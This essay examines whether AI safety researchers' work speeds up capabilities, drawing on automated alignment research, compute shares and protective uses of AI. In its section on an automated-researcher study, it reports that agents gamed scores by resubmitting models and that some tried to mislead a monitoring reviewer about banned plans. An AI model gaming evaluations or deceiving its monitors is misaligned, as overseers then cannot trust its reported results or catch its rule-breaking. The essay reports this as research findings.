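These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work for weeks without an agreement or law requiring it. They are weaker evidence that one company's restraint leads others to show restraint. Each company had found dangerous behaviour in its own systems, which was reason enough to pause regardless of what its competitors were doing. The pauses were also too short and limited to show whether a rival would use a longer one to get ahead.

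The companies also could not expect the US government to make everyone slow down. In late September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI and had said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". Semafor had reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could slow down without regulation. A developer that shares this doubt will hold back only in emergencies.

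### What carries over to a single researcher?

Anthropic's reason for not pausing unilaterally applies poorly to an individual researcher. A company that stops training models may lose customers, staff and eventually its access to frontier systems. A researcher who withholds one training method may lose a paper but can continue doing safety research. Competitors also gain little from the researcher's restraint, because they don't learn that the method exists.

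Nobody can copy restraint they can't see, so a private decision to avoid a topic won't start a norm, though it may still be right. The spread of company frameworks suggests that a researcher has a better chance of influencing others with an easy, visible practice, such as reporting a method's effect on general capabilities next to its effect on safety.

The unilateralist's curse applies here with little change. Suppose four groups independently find a trick that makes training cheaper and also helps a little with safety. Three keep it to themselves, and the fourth publishes because it rates the safety benefit most highly. Before publishing, a researcher should ask whether others have probably had the same idea, and treat their silence as some evidence against publishing. Talking to a few colleagues who are free to disagree would provide better evidence. If nobody else is likely to have the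 idea for years, there is less reason to suspect that others have already decided against publishing it, but publishing could then bring powerful AI forward by much more.

Taking a job at a frontier company is a separate decision, because the company will usually build its next model with or without one more employee. Someone who works on capabilities there full time may speed up the field about ten times as much as an average safety researcher does by accident. For a safety researcher, whether the access the job provides improves their research probably matters more than the small speedup. For someone who does capabilities research in the hope of gaining influence later, the benefit depends on being promoted, which may never happen, and on keeping the same priorities until then.

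## Does the rule hold when AI systems do the research?

The rule still works for judging the research an AI system produces, but it works poorly for judging the system itself. To do safety research without constant help, an AI system has to read papers, plan experiments, write code and reason about the results. The 2022 rule counts planning and reasoning as general capabilities, so someone who followed its strict form would have refused to build such systems, which some developers now hope will solve alignment.

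OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the hope of automating safety research as one reason to automate AI research, since "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". But an automated safety researcher can also work on capabilities. An agent that can find a training method to make models more honest can probably look for one that makes them better at mathematics.

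Using such an agent is different from improving it. If a researcher asks an existing model to find a fix for overconfidence, the model doesn't become more capable, and the rule applies to the fix as it would if a human had found it. But if the researcher trains the model to choose better experiments, everyone who uses it to build stronger AI also benefits.

### What have automated safety researchers achieved?

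Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of language models. They chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

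1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results that the other agents had posted.
2. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests.

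The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a model's honesty rate from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap, or 30 of 60 percentage points. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third scores 40%, and a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero.

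The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten failures. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

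The contest favoured the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The scoring also put people at a disadvantage because an idea that made no progress on even one test scored zero, and they couldn't check for this beforehand. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on capabilities. The researchers treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

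They also compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Both groups began by reading the same human research, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are useless to the agents.

A second monitor, which read the records afterwards, caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such intentions in its written reasoning, but future models may not.

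In a further experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet produced some 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet had used that audit to choose among its attempts, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would persist after extensive training on other tasks.

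The researchers wanted to keep the model useful, so they rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They did not reject methods that raised those scores, but they would need to do so to test the rule against advancing capabilities. This check would be easy to add because the evaluator already measures all three scores. Agents could then search for methods that improve safety without improving capabilities, which people have only had time to do for a few methods at once.

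### How much AI development is already automated?

Agents are also doing a growing share of capabilities research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. This is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 by the research group Epoch AI. At level 5, an AI system works without a person, which Anthropic had not reached in any of the work it measured.

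Leading 26% of the work doesn't make research 26% faster. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, and the steps follow one another, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if AI finished 26% of the work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic also says that AI leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work. If AI doubled the speed of 90% of the work, research would be about 1.8 times as fast. This may help explain why Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace by September. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one bottleneck, the need for people to review the code Claude writes.

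That finding may not hold for long. In November, thezvi's newsletter *AI #193* quoted an amended filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

All these figures come from Anthropic's assessment of itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was low, and found the case inadequately supported. One of METR's criticisms was that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI fully automates it.

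### Does automation favour safety or capabilities?

AI agents make the fastest progress on tasks with a clear score, and capabilities research has more of these than safety research. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls them "number-go-up" tasks, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Benchmarks for automating capabilities research already exist, and some data companies sell tasks of this kind. Safety research has some too, such as resistance to jailbreaks, but it is hard to score whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models. frmsaul wants the safety community to build more safety benchmarks so that agents improve at both kinds of research equally fast.

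This could help, but a benchmark that rewards agents for choosing good experiments can also train them to do capabilities research. One that rewards them for detecting a specific kind of deception is less likely to do so.

The August study covered the part of safety work that is easiest to score. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, making a particular model more aligned, and doing conceptual research on what alignment should mean and how to measure it. The agents in the study did the second type, making models more aligned on tests that people had already written. No such tests exist for failures that nobody has noticed or learned to measure, so the agents had nothing to optimise there.

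Errors in conceptual research are also harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated safety research could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. In this scenario, agents produce convincing but mistaken arguments that the next model is safe, neither people nor other agents notice the mistakes, and developers go ahead with false confidence. An equivalent mistake in capabilities research usually does less harm, because the developer sees that the new model performs badly.

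Capabilities research also gets more computing power. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Safety's share was about 12% in research done by AI. Capabilities therefore got roughly 16 times as much as safety overall and seven times as much in the research done by AI. Anthropic calls the safety shares conservative because it counted work as capabilities research if it helped both equally.

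The higher safety share in automated research is mildly encouraging, but it comes from one week at one company that emphasises safety, and it reflects priorities that a company can change. Restricting one project does not by itself free computing power for safety. In August, after OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra because of possible critical cyber capabilities, the computing power used to train models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. The computing power used to train other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop.

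On present evidence, automation favours capabilities over safety, mainly because capabilities are easier to measure and get more resources. Christiano, whose 2023 arguments suggested that safety researchers' side effects on capabilities were small, is now worried about the speed of the whole field. In his 2026 lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he expects automated research to bring much faster capability gains within a year or two, and thinks developers should probably slow down now.

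### What can't cheap labour speed up?

Automation makes research labour more plentiful, but some steps still have to follow one another. Suppose the remaining safety work consists of 600 researcher-years that can be divided among researchers, and a series of experiments that takes three years because each depends on the last. With 60 researchers, the shared work takes ten years. If agents do the work of 600 researchers, it takes one year, but safety research as a whole takes three because of the experiments. Soares's worry about serial time therefore becomes more important as labour becomes more plentiful, unless agents also find ways to shorten the experiments.

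The August study was quick because each training run took only half an hour. In 48 hours, five agents could make about 150 attempts, or 30 each, and learn from every result. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. At three days per attempt, 30 rounds would take 90 days. A developer could run all 150 attempts at the same time, but none could build on the results of the others. The researchers worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

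Capabilities research has similar limits. Trammell argues in an analysis for Epoch AI that research needs "parallelization technology", meaning tools for dividing work among many researchers and combining their results. One example he gives is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research labour grows, AI progress can accelerate as explosively as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than the labour supply grows but faster than the rest of technology, the explosion is slower. If it improves more slowly still, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

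Trammell expects AI agents to be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and results without years of training. But copies of one model have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The August study offers a little evidence for both points. When the researchers removed the forum where agents shared their results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap for sycophancy, down from 23.3%, though each version was run only once. The agents also had similar ideas, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. This didn't obviously hurt their results, since runs that explored more varied ideas did no better. It might matter more on problems where the standard technique is wrong.

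These limits suggest that safety researchers should worry most about side effects that remove bottlenecks in capabilities research. If capabilities developers soon have more research labour than they can use, an ordinary idea from a safety paper will add little to their progress, but a better way to coordinate thousands of agents, or to predict the result of a long experiment from a short one, could let them use more of that labour. Safety researchers want both tools for their own work, and Chen and colleagues propose the second as a research direction, but developing either would be hard to reconcile with the strict form of the rule.

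### Speeding up protective uses instead

Another response is to use AI for protective work as early as possible, rather than treating restraint as the main contribution. This follows the half of Bostrom's principle that Toby Ord emphasised, which is to speed up protective technologies.

Joe Carlsmith develops the idea in his essay *AI for AI safety* (2025), which describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps developers build more capable AI. In the other, it helps people make AI safer, evaluate its risks and restrain its development. Carlsmith hopes to strengthen the second loop while AI systems are useful enough to help but still too weak to overpower people. He accepts that the same abilities drive both loops. Unlike a pure acceleration strategy, his plan therefore also requires restraint, so that people spend as long as possible in this period and use the AI labour well.

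In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought focus on particular applications, such as tools for forecasting, for negotiating and verifying agreements, and for screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. A team can speed up these applications by collecting the right data, designing a good product or persuading institutions to use it. This work mostly avoids advancing capabilities, because it applies abilities that the underlying models already have. Building a treaty-verification tool two years sooner, for example, does little to help anyone train a stronger model. Automated safety research, which is also on their list, is an exception because it needs general research skill.

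Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Many of his examples, such as better air filtration against pandemics and more secure software, have little to do with AI. Someone who improves air filters can't accidentally speed up AI, so this kind of work is the most complete answer to the worry about advancing capabilities. It offers less protection against a misaligned superintelligence, which might find an attack that nobody had prepared for. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin discussed the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two as a fallback for the most dangerous period.

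A safety researcher can usually follow the rule and still work on protective technology, because building an application on an existing model satisfies the rule. The two conflict only when a protective project needs a model that is better at research in general. Even then, the researcher can prepare the data, tests and monitoring while a developer builds the model.

### Can a safety team's tool now spread faster than a paper?

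A tool can probably spread faster, because users can run it without working out how to build it. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton released the code for an agent that automatically finds training fixes for safety failures (*A3*). Anthropic also released the code behind the August study. Someone could replace its deception tests with mathematics tests and keep most of the system.

Papers are becoming easier to use as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published papers in one benchmark to nearly all of them in fifteen months. If an agent can turn a paper into working code overnight, withholding the code when publishing a method no longer slows others down much. This evidence is indirect, since a developer still has to notice a method and decide to include it in a large training run.

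A publication can do more harm when its methods spread faster. Suppose another group would discover and start using a training method in six months. If the group needs five months to adopt the method from a paper, publishing now brings its use forward by one month. If adoption takes two weeks, publishing brings it forward by five and a half months. But automation also speeds up independent discovery. If agents elsewhere would find and start using the same method in a month, and adopting it from a paper takes two weeks, publishing brings its use forward by only two weeks.

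Tools also change the estimate of how much one person advances capabilities. An average safety researcher might advance them by 2.6 minutes a year. A tool that made every capabilities researcher 0.1% more productive for a year would advance them by nearly nine hours, or about 200 times as much. If someone else would have released an equivalent tool a month later, the effect falls to 44 minutes.

The tool also speeds up safety research. If losing a month means losing ten months of safety research, as guessed earlier, the tool has to make the whole safety field about 1% more productive to make up for a 0.1% gain in capabilities. A system built around safety tests might do that, but a general research assistant that is equally useful to both fields would not.

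A safety team can keep much of a tool's benefit by releasing the parts specific to safety, such as its tests and its monitors for cheating, and holding back general improvements in how agents plan and coordinate. Holding these back matters most when the team is ahead of the capabilities developers. There is probably little reason to keep an ordinary research loop secret, because those developers already run their own. OpenAI's research organisation, for example, was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour by mid-August.
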